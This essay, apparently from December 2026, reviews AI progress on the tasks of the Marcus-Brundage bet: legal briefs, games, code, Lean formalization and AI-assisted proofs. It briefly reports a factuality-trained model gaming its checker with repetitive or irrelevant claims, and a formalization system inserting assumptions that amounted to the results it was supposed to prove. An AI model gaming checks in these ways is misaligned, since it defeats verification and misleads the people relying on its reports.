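The biographies and obituaries have to be engaging, match those in The New York Times in length and quality, and avoid "obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources". *Beyond Precision* (2026) measured something close to the last condition. For every model and every kind of subject it tested, the largest share of the claims in long factual writing had no support in the evidence the researchers retrieved.

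But an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) examined 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory, starting from a subject and following links to more obscure ones. Outside sources confirmed 94 percent of the claims close to the starting subject but only 56 percent of those far from it. At every distance, fewer than 2 percent of the claims were false. Nobody could check the other unconfirmed claims, mostly because Wikipedia had little or nothing about the subject.

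The source used to check claims can greatly change the measured accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked claims from the same biographies against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and measured accuracy for longer biographies was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia.

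Marcus would be right to answer that even a 2 percent error rate is too high. If a Times-length obituary contains 60 factual claims, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, the average obituary would contain 1.2 false claims, and only 30 percent of obituaries would contain none. At a rate of 0.2 percent, 89 percent would contain none. *Beyond Precision* also found that biographies contained more claims that contradicted the evidence than any other kind of writing it tested.

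However, the *LLMPEDIA* figures are for models writing from memory, and an obituary writer normally has sources. A team could give the AI a file of newspaper clippings and official records and have a second model check every sentence of the draft against it. The word "obvious" also makes the standard easier to meet. A marriage to someone the subject never met would be an obvious error, but few readers would say the same of a graduation date that is off by a year.

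The harder requirement may be the quality of the writing, because training a model to be more factual can produce text that the Times would not publish as an obituary. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that the most accurate of the training methods it compared produced very few claims. Another method raised a model's score by producing repetitive or irrelevant claims that the checker counted as supported.

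A good obituary often also depends on interviews with relatives and colleagues, and the terms don't specify whether the AI may start from a reporter's notes. If it may, the task looks feasible now. If the AI has to do the interviews itself, the task also tests reporting, which seems more than Marcus and Brundage had in mind.

### Learning an unfamiliar video game

The strongest evidence against Marcus's tally appeared the day after he published it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general test of this kind that AI had not yet mastered. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 99.9 percent and had needed fewer actions than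 the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. The run cost about $19,000, a small part of what the bet allows.

Astra scored that well only when the software preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves, along with its notes, and condensed that reasoning when it became too long. In the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 percent.

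OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. The settings contain no information about any game. They let the model keep its reasoning from a few moves earlier, which human players are free to do, so a panel should probably allow them rather than count them as outside help.

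By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapted setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner of the separate open competition, whose entries have to run offline, scored 72.56 percent.

Astra's play also bears on Marcus's case for symbol manipulation. According to ARC Prize, the model described each game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the pieces. Nobody had built in a separate symbolic system, so this approach is closer to what Scott Alexander expected in 2022 than to what Marcus recommended.

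But the ARC games wait for the player to move, and the bet requires "almost any new video game". *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) describes two experiments on games that don't wait. On four game benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points when the game paused while it thought and 17.6 when the game kept running. A far smaller model trained specifically for games fell only from about 34 to 29.5, so it beat Sol when the games kept running. In the second experiment, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat a faster rival in five of six types of game when the games paused. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, against the rival's 13.5.

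A nineteen-second delay would rule out most action games, including racing games, however well the model understood them. Excluding action games would leave out a large part of what people mean by video games.

Seeing the screen correctly is another difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, which removed most of the visual work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. This is only rough evidence that perception had been the main obstacle for that model, because some puzzles were spatial and the text versions could not copy them exactly.

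*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of unfamiliar games. It tested 14 models on 5,734 games by independent developers, most of them obscure enough that the models were unlikely to have been trained on a walkthrough. The models got each game's title, genre and any instructions from its developer, and the game paused while the model computed its next move. Even so, the models made at least "partial" progress in only a minority of the games, which required raising the score or reaching a new area.

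That is a poor result on games people can pick up within seconds. But all 14 models were small open-weight ones, and most could use only about a page of text to think before each action. Varghese and colleagues did not test systems like Astra, which might do far better. The study is more useful as a template for the judges, who could pick 50 games at random from a collection like this and watch AI play them.

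OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*, which takes a person many hours and a good deal of planning. This is weaker evidence because the game is famous, turn-based and from 2004, and there are many guides to it online.

The bet's ten person-weeks might be enough to deal with the delay. Luo and colleagues describe a computer-controlled teammate in the shooting game *PUBG* in which a language model makes the larger decisions and a faster program handles movement and combat. But its developers designed it for one game, and a team would need a fast program that worked on unfamiliar games. AI had very likely met most of this requirement by September 2026 if the judges let the games pause, but probably had not if they insist on normal speed.

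### Briefs that cite only real cases

Marcus's condition that AI write briefs "without hallucinating any cases" addresses a real problem. In the famous 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Other lawyers have since made the same mistake.

Court filings that cite invented cases are bad evidence about what the best AI systems can do. An invented case reaches a judge only if the AI makes it up and the lawyer files it without checking. The lawyer may also have used a free chatbot with no access to a legal database. And a count of these filings leaves out the AI-assisted briefs that contained no invented cases, which nobody has reason to report.

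The count can rise while the systems improve. If lawyers file 1,000 briefs written with AI in one year and 5 percent contain an invented case, there are 50 bad filings. If they file 20,000 a few years later and only 1 percent are bad, there are 200, although the rate has fallen by four fifths.

An invented case is also among the easiest hallucinations to catch, because a program can look up every citation in a database of court decisions. Suppose a model invents one in every 100 citations and each brief has 30 citations. About 26 percent of its briefs would contain at least one invented case. If a program caught 99 percent of the invented cases, that would fall to about 0.3 percent. Building the program would take a small part of the ten person-weeks.

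The check would not catch a real case that the AI cites for something the court never said. Taken literally, the bet forbids only invented cases, but a panel would probably also fail a brief that misstates the law, since such a brief is hardly "cogent". Someone would have to read the decisions to catch these errors, which is slower but well within the budget.

The judges would then have to decide what counts as persuasive and which lawyers to compare the AI with. This is presumably one of the bet's two expert-level tasks, but expert lawyers vary widely in skill. The obvious test is to give experienced lawyers several pairs of briefs from the same side of the same case, one by a practising lawyer and one by the AI, without telling them which is which. If they preferred the AI's brief about half the time, it would be hard to argue that the task was beyond it. The judges would also have to give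 both writers the same evidence and deadline.

Writing the legal briefs looks feasible at the standard of an average practitioner, since a team can easily prevent invented cases. A panel that expected briefs to match those of the country's best advocates would be applying a much higher standard than the task's wording suggests.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

AI long ago exceeded the length of code the bet requires. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The original code had about 535,000 lines, more than 50 times the number Marcus and Brundage require.

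But porting is a different job from the one in the bet. The old program already determines what the new one should do in every situation, so engineers can check the port by running both versions on the same input and comparing the results. The person in charge of the Bun port was also an expert who could tell when something had gone wrong.

The system in the bet starts from a description in ordinary language, or from a conversation with a user who may know nothing about programming. Someone who asks for a program to manage a bakery's orders has probably not decided what should happen when a customer cancels a wedding cake after the bakery has bought the ingredients. The program has to do something in that case, and with no older version to consult, whatever it does might count as a bug.

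A closer example is a game called Saltline. According to Luo and colleagues, an Anthropic engineer reported that Claude Fable 5.2 built the first version of this browser-based first-person shooter from a single prompt, in about eight hours and without human feedback. The model worked from a description, and a shooter is a fairly complicated program. Still, an Anthropic engineer is not a typical non-expert, and people can enjoy a game for hours without noticing its bugs. "First version" also suggests that something was left to fix.

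The requirement that the code be "bug-free" makes the task much harder than it may look. Suppose a system's code contains an average of one bug per 10,000 lines, scattered at random. A 10,000-line program would have at least one bug about 63 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance of having none, the system would need to average no more than one bug per 95,000 lines or so.

The conversation with the user helps somewhat, because the AI can ask about cancelled cakes before it writes anything. But judges can't prove by testing that a program has no bugs. A panel that tried out the program for an afternoon might pass it, while one that hired professional testers for a month might not. As with Manifold's version of the task in Marcus's offer to Musk, the sensible solution would be to allow no more bugs than a good human programmer leaves behind. Almost no human or machine could pass on a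 literal reading, but a leading system could probably meet this looser standard, at least with programs of ordinary difficulty.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Marcus and Brundage use the word "reliably" only for novels and code, but the other four tasks also demand consistency. Three of them forbid some kind of invented material, and the fourth covers "almost any new video game." An AI that could do these things only some of the time would meet none of the six conditions as written.

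The two sides are most likely to talk past each other here. Brundage's supporters can point to a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score or half a million lines of ported code, while Marcus's can point to the latest lawyer to be fined. Both sets of facts are real, but the first concerns the best performance of the best systems, and the second concerns the worst performance of ordinary systems used carelessly.

Marcus has good reasons for caring about consistency. It was the main theme of his criticism in 2022, and it affects how useful the systems are. If a lawyer has to check every citation, the AI saves less time. Recent evidence also supports his view. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that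 standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last tendency matters for the bet because checking is the cheapest way to make a system more reliable. When a program can check the output, as with citations, developers can remove most errors with money and effort. A model that can't recognize work better than its own will be less help in judging whether an obituary is engaging or an interpretation of a novel is good.

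Marcus's standard for people, however, is looser than his standard for machines. In the September post, he wrote that there were still "a zillion things smart people can (usually) do" that AI struggled with. One of his examples was not making things up, with exceptions for people who choose to, are on drugs or have brain damage. "Usually" is a large concession. Bamman and colleagues had the films in front of them and still missed 18 percent of the questions. If people only have to be right usually, it is hard to see why an AI should have to be right always, unless the task explicitly demands it, as the legal one does.

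His tally of about zero is defensible if "solved" means that someone has demonstrated the ability consistently enough to convince an independent panel. Nobody can have done that yet, because there is no panel. But the bet's terms are about what is feasible within the budget, and by that standard zero was probably too low even in September. The novel, obituary and legal tasks seem the most likely to count, and the film task may well count too.

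Showing that a system is consistent will take more work than the bettors seem to have planned for. A system that writes ten flawless briefs in a row could still have a true success rate as low as 74 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is at least 95 percent would require someone to read 59 briefs in a row and find them all flawless.

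## Where AI stood in December 2026 on the four hardest tasks of the Marcus-Brundage bet

The last four tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries and formalizing published proofs. They will probably decide the bet. Even if AI can do all of the first six tasks, Brundage needs it to do two of these four to win, and he needs one more for each of the first six that it can't do.

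Brundage's easiest route to eight tasks is through mathematics. If AI completes the first six, and the judges accept that it can formalize proofs and also count a mathematical result as a scientific discovery, he can reach eight. If they accept only the proofs, he also needs a screenplay or a pair of books that could compete for a prize. If AI fails any of the first six, for example because the judges insist on video games at normal speed, mathematics alone won't be enough.

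### Turning published papers into Lean

Most mathematicians who formalize proofs use Lean, a programming language with a checker that verifies every logical step. Its shared library, Mathlib, has more than two million lines of definitions and theorems. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that in February 2026 formalizing a research paper was still "far from trivial" even with AI, and that the resulting code was very poor. He and a collaborator nevertheless formalized two of their papers within a month.

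By October, formalizing proofs with AI was close to routine for some people. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists several papers and classic theorems that he and his collaborators had formalized in two or three weeks. One was a 145-page paper of his own, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of code. He recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, and ideally both. His part was to collect the sources, write instructions and set up one AI agent to manage up to a dozen others. The agents fix the wording of the most important statements early, so none can later change a theorem to make it easier to prove.

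The bet's suggested limit of $1 million in computing allows $50,000 for each of the 20 papers in the test. *Beyond the Library* (2026) formalized seven research papers for about $1,200 in subscription fees, so cost is not the obstacle. In November, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor published prompts in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* meant for any paper under 150 pages that depends only on its own contents and Mathlib. Marcus and Brundage's amended terms describe nearly the same kind of paper.

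These reports come from enthusiasts, who mostly chose their own papers and knew what every statement was supposed to mean. They are also less likely to blog about their failures than their successes. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) is more informative about failures because it reports partial results too, with 20 papers in economics and computation formalized fully and four only partially.

The experiment most like the bet's test had a weaker result. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated system 20 research papers on mathematical optimization. The system split them into 494 definitions, lemmas, theorems and other items, wrote each in Lean, proved those that needed proof and assembled one project per paper. All 20 projects passed Lean's checks with no gaps. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers and found 473 of the 494 faithful. The other 21 were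 spread over seven papers, so the system translated 13 of the 20 papers faithfully throughout.

An unfaithful statement can be valid Lean. When the system repeatedly failed to prove something, it could add an assumption, and in one example it assumed the key facts it was supposed to derive.

On a strict reading, 13 out of 20 papers fails the bet's test badly, because the test requires every statement in every paper to be right. A system would need to be faithful on about 99.86 percent of statements to have an even chance of getting all 494 right, and this one managed 95.7 percent.

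Checking could close much of the gap. If a reviewer independently had a 90 percent chance of catching each of the 21 errors, the chance of catching them all would be 11 percent. A 99 percent chance per error would raise that to 81 percent. The proof task also lacks the "little or no human involvement" clause that applies to the books, screenplays and discoveries, so a team might be allowed to spend its ten person-weeks on review, or about 20 hours per paper.

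Optimization is only one field, however, and Bai and colleagues had first built a library of background results for it, partly from a textbook. The bet requires papers from different areas, so a team couldn't prepare this way without knowing which areas the judges would choose. But the system ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which was not the best model available by the end of the year.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields but removed the problem of fidelity by using formal statements written by human experts. The AI received a theorem in Lean and a proof in English, and had to write the proof in Lean for at most $200. The 341 tasks came from 24 advanced sources. GPT-6 Astra completed 281, and the eight other models together completed only one that Astra did not. Most of the work was building theory that Mathlib lacked, as supporting material made up 94 percent of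 the proof code that Astra's solutions relied on.

At Astra's rate of 82 percent, 20 successes in a row would happen about 2 percent of the time. But Arnal and colleagues deliberately chose theorems beyond Mathlib's direct coverage, while the amended bet limits how far a proof can stray from existing libraries. The bet also allows 250 times as much money per paper. Trying again might not help much, because in a smaller trial GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 of 72 problems in each of three runs, and only 45 different problems across all three.

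The most impressive results are for theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote out the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand and let anyone submit formal proofs. Within seven weeks, entrants had proved 40 of them. Entrants could use any budget and any amount of human help, so this was not a controlled test.

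| Test | Who wrote the formal statements | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | AI | 13 of 20 papers faithful throughout |
| Arnal and colleagues | Human experts | 281 of 341 theorems |
| Browning and colleagues | Human experts | 40 of 50 theorems |

The 50 *Annals* papers were mostly the easy ones to state. The journal published 207 papers in the period, and Browning and colleagues judged that Mathlib already had all the definitions needed to state the main theorem for only 40 of them. Theorems in fields such as symplectic geometry were often "essentially impossible to even state". The difficulty of the task therefore depends heavily on how many additional pages a proof may rely on, a number Marcus and Brundage never announced. A low limit would restrict the judges to the minority of papers that suit AI best, while a high one may require the AI to build whole theories first.

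### Why a new proof is not a translation

In September an internal Claude model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof runs to 129 pages and rests on decades of earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the model worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to do the same, noted in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the model followed a 1995 exposition of the proof instead of the more modern argument he is formalizing.

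A system that can work through that argument can presumably follow the logic of an ordinary paper. But Fermat's Last Theorem is easier than an ordinary paper in one respect, because it takes one line to state and anyone who reads Lean can confirm that the formal version means the same thing. If Claude had misread a lemma in the 1995 exposition but found another way to prove the theorem, the proof would still be valid.

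An AI looking for a new proof has the same freedom to choose any definitions and any route, and to abandon a lemma that turns out to be awkward. When it translates a published proof, it has to follow the choices already made in the paper. A Lean proof of the same theorem by a different argument might be excellent mathematics, but it would not "convert" the paper's proof. The 40 *Annals* successes may include some proofs of this kind, because the checker tested only whether a submission proved the theorem.

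Lean can't compare its own statements with English ones. As Liehr and colleagues put it, a Lean certificate does not show that a statement "means what you think it means". In the slides *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, put this first among four obstacles to formalizing mathematics on a large scale. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, complained that many of the paired English and Lean versions in OpenAI's October release of results differed in subtle or significant ways. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to keep the paper's author involved, but the bet's judges may not be able to consult 20 authors.

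Published papers also contain slips. When Browning and colleagues had AI models audit their work, the models found that the theorem was false as printed in seven of the 50 papers, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. If 14 percent of papers have such a slip, a random set of 20 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Bai and colleagues' reviewers accepted an added assumption if the rest of the paper supported it. That seems a sensible rule for the judges too.

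The same audit found mistakes in the human experts' formal statements for 11 of the 50 papers. At that error rate, experts would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting 20 papers right without rechecking their work. Formalization therefore seems feasible within the bet's budget, and Marcus's September tally of about zero is hardest to defend on this task. Getting all 20 right on the first attempt would still have been a gamble in December 2026.

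### Three mathematical discoveries

The Jacobian conjecture, which Anthropic's Fable model disproved in July, is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, you can always work out the input from the output. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, describes the counterexample, a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place, so you can't tell from the output which point was the input.

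AI found the answer to a problem that people had chosen. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested it to Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the result. Anyone can check the answer with routine algebra, though Mathew told Roytburg that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about why it works.

On October 26, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, along with a Lean proof. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. In a 3-SAT puzzle, many short logical conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, must all hold at once. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis in many arguments that other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in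 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days.

Humans did very little of this work, at least at Anthropic. The company reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Claude can't have been following a published solution.

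The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives an accessible version. Suppose each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x), independently of the others. The hypothesis is that the number of primes up to n differs from what this would predict by not much more than √n.

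On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof made with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the communities used several independent checkers, so the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. Aaronson noted that several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none that had a Lean certificate.

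*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's letter, which is the best evidence about who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. One was to apply the theta lift, a standard operation in modern number theory, in a chain whose length grows with the square root of the number of terms. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to praise Claude, but praising it also reduces his own share of the credit for such a famous result.

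### Marcus's reply and the answers to it

Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. His main objection was that an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the AI for months, and he thought current AI could not have produced the proof alone. He added that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

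On the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus seems to be right about the guidance, but the 3-SAT algorithm is good evidence that AI doesn't need this much help with every major result. Alpöge's account also suggests that Claude supplied much of the hard mathematics once he had set the direction.

Marcus also stressed how much the proof owed to Lean, which he called a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and to Mathlib, which many people had spent years building. "Solving" is an overstatement, since Lean mainly checked steps that somebody else had to find, and the new proof is about eight times as long as Mathlib. But Marcus is right that the checking matters. When Arnal and colleagues removed both tools that let a model test its Lean code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only four of 72 problems, down from 43 or 44. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because any programmer would do worse without being able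 to run a program, and the experiment did not test whether models can find proofs in English.

Marcus's larger point was that there was no reason to expect similar results in biology, business or robotics, because most fields lack the mechanical verification that mathematics has. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing feat that led to little else. The comparison fits Lean and Mathlib better than Claude, because Deep Blue was built to play chess, while Claude models also write software and prose.

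Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming conclusion, which Mowshowitz quotes. He expected the methods to generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making AI better. He also argued that this result could not be explained by AI solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky and Marcus both think that AI will do best where it can check its answers, but Yudkowsky thinks this covers some of the most consequential work in the world. Williams considered it an open question, and allowed that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

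Marcus also wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof. Alpöge described several, and Torres lists coverage in which two number theorists were already discussing what the new ideas might lead to. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so it was too early for anyone to be sure. Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to understand it.

The argument about generality matters less for the bet because its terms test generality by requiring eight different tasks. A discovery that led to nothing outside mathematics could still complete one of them.

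### Would judges call it a scientific discovery?

The task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proof separates mathematics from the empirical sciences because it can deliver a certainty that evidence can't. A strict panel could cite that distinction to rule out all three results.

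However, "Nobel-caliber" describes a discovery's importance, not its eligibility for particular prizes. The Nobel committees have themselves been flexible, as when the 2024 physics prize went to Hinton and John Hopfield for work on neural networks. A panel with broad discretion could reasonably accept the solution to a problem that the best minds in a field had failed to solve for 167 years.

"Paradigm-shifting" may be the harder condition to meet. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof confirmed what they expected, although its methods may eventually change the field. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meets it better, because researchers had based a large body of work on that hypothesis.

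It also best fits "little or no human involvement". A panel would probably reject the Riemann proof for having too much, even though the timeline in Alpöge's letter covers less than six weeks, within the ten person-weeks the bet allows. The Jacobian counterexample is harder to classify because people supplied the question. If choosing the problem counts as involvement, AI would also have to be good at asking questions, and in July Buzzard told Roytburg that machines were "abysmal" at it. That standard seems too strict, because scientists regularly win prizes for answering questions other people posed.

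If the panel insists on natural science, Brundage's position is much weaker. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on unpublished physics problems, which shows that it can do expert calculations, but answering a set question is not discovering something about nature. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is closer to physics. The AI found solutions that "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. This is an important fact about the equations, but establishing it required no measurements of a fluid.

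Experiments also take time. If an AI designed a revolutionary drug in the summer of 2027, the clinical trials would still be running when the judges met. Shafto's slides draw a related distinction, describing quantum information as well suited to formal methods and behavioural science as poorly suited, because behavioural theories are too limited to make clear what should be formalized. A discovery that follows from existing theory and data, or that a laboratory can confirm in weeks, would have a much better chance of being accepted before the panel rules.

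### Books and screenplays

The book task requires both fiction and non-fiction, and AI has a particular handicap with non-fiction. Matthew Desmond, who won a Pulitzer in 2017 for *Evicted*, lived in Milwaukee among tenants who were losing their homes. An AI agent can't do that, but it can search digitized archives and write to people for interviews, so a history or a biography of someone long dead is more plausible.

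AI has done well in some blind comparisons of fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of 50 award-winning authors by models and by people with graduate training in creative writing. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models worked only from instructions and examples, but they preferred the AI's passages after the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works.

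The bet permits that sort of tailoring. But the passages were at most 450 words long, and a 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long. A short passage doesn't need a plot or a character who changes. The models were also copying other people's styles, and a prize jury would be unlikely to reward a novel for imitating a previous winner well.

A novel containing some AI text won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, in January 2024. Its author, Rie Kudan, said that about 5 percent of the book came directly from ChatGPT, which she had used for a chatbot's replies in the story. The award shows that literary judges will tolerate AI's sentences where they suit the book, but Kudan wrote nearly all of this one herself.

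Experts disagree about what deserves a Pulitzer even when humans wrote all the entries. In 2012 the fiction jury read about 300 books and recommended three, but the Pulitzer board gave the prize to none of them. Had an AI written one of the three, Brundage could have argued that it was among the best 1 percent of the year's submissions, and Marcus that it wasn't good enough to win. The word "caliber" suggests that a finalist should count, but the bet's terms don't specify whether it does.

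A screenplay is probably easier to write than a novel because it is much shorter, which leaves less room for the plot to become incoherent. It is harder to judge fairly, though, because Oscar voters see a finished film, with its actors, music and editing, while the judges would have only the script. They could ask professional script readers to rank the AI's work among unproduced screenplays by Oscar-nominated writers, without telling the readers who wrote each one.

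Brundage would be unwise to rely on either literary task, especially since models evaluate their own work poorly. The screenplay does seem more achievable than the two books.

### How the forecasts have aged

None of these results existed when Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17 percent chance in January 2025. Forecasters have since greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress, particularly in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that just before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus users expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and that in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, because people don't revise them every week. But the leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, a group of highly accurate forecasters gave only a 10 percent chance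 that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

Before the proof, prediction markets gave a 5 percent chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Within a week of the proof, the odds were above 50 percent, which Mowshowitz called an overreaction.

The 17 percent forecast should probably be higher now, but not by as much as the mathematics alone would suggest. Suppose the chances of success by the end of 2027 are 85 percent for the proofs, 50 percent for a discovery, 30 percent for a screenplay and 20 percent for the books, and that the four are independent. These are rough guesses, but they show how Brundage's position depends on the first six tasks:

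| Successes among the first six | Needed from the last four | Brundage's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 65% |
| 5 | 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 4 | 3% |

If AI has a 40 percent chance of completing all of the first six tasks, a 35 percent chance of completing exactly five and a 15 percent chance of completing exactly four, Brundage's overall chance of winning is about 34 percent. That is twice the 2025 forecast but far below the 91 percent he needed to break even at the stated stakes. A ruling that mathematics is not science might reduce the chance of a discovery to 10 percent, which would lower the 65 percent in the top row to 44. A single failure among the first six tasks would lower his chance by about twice as much.
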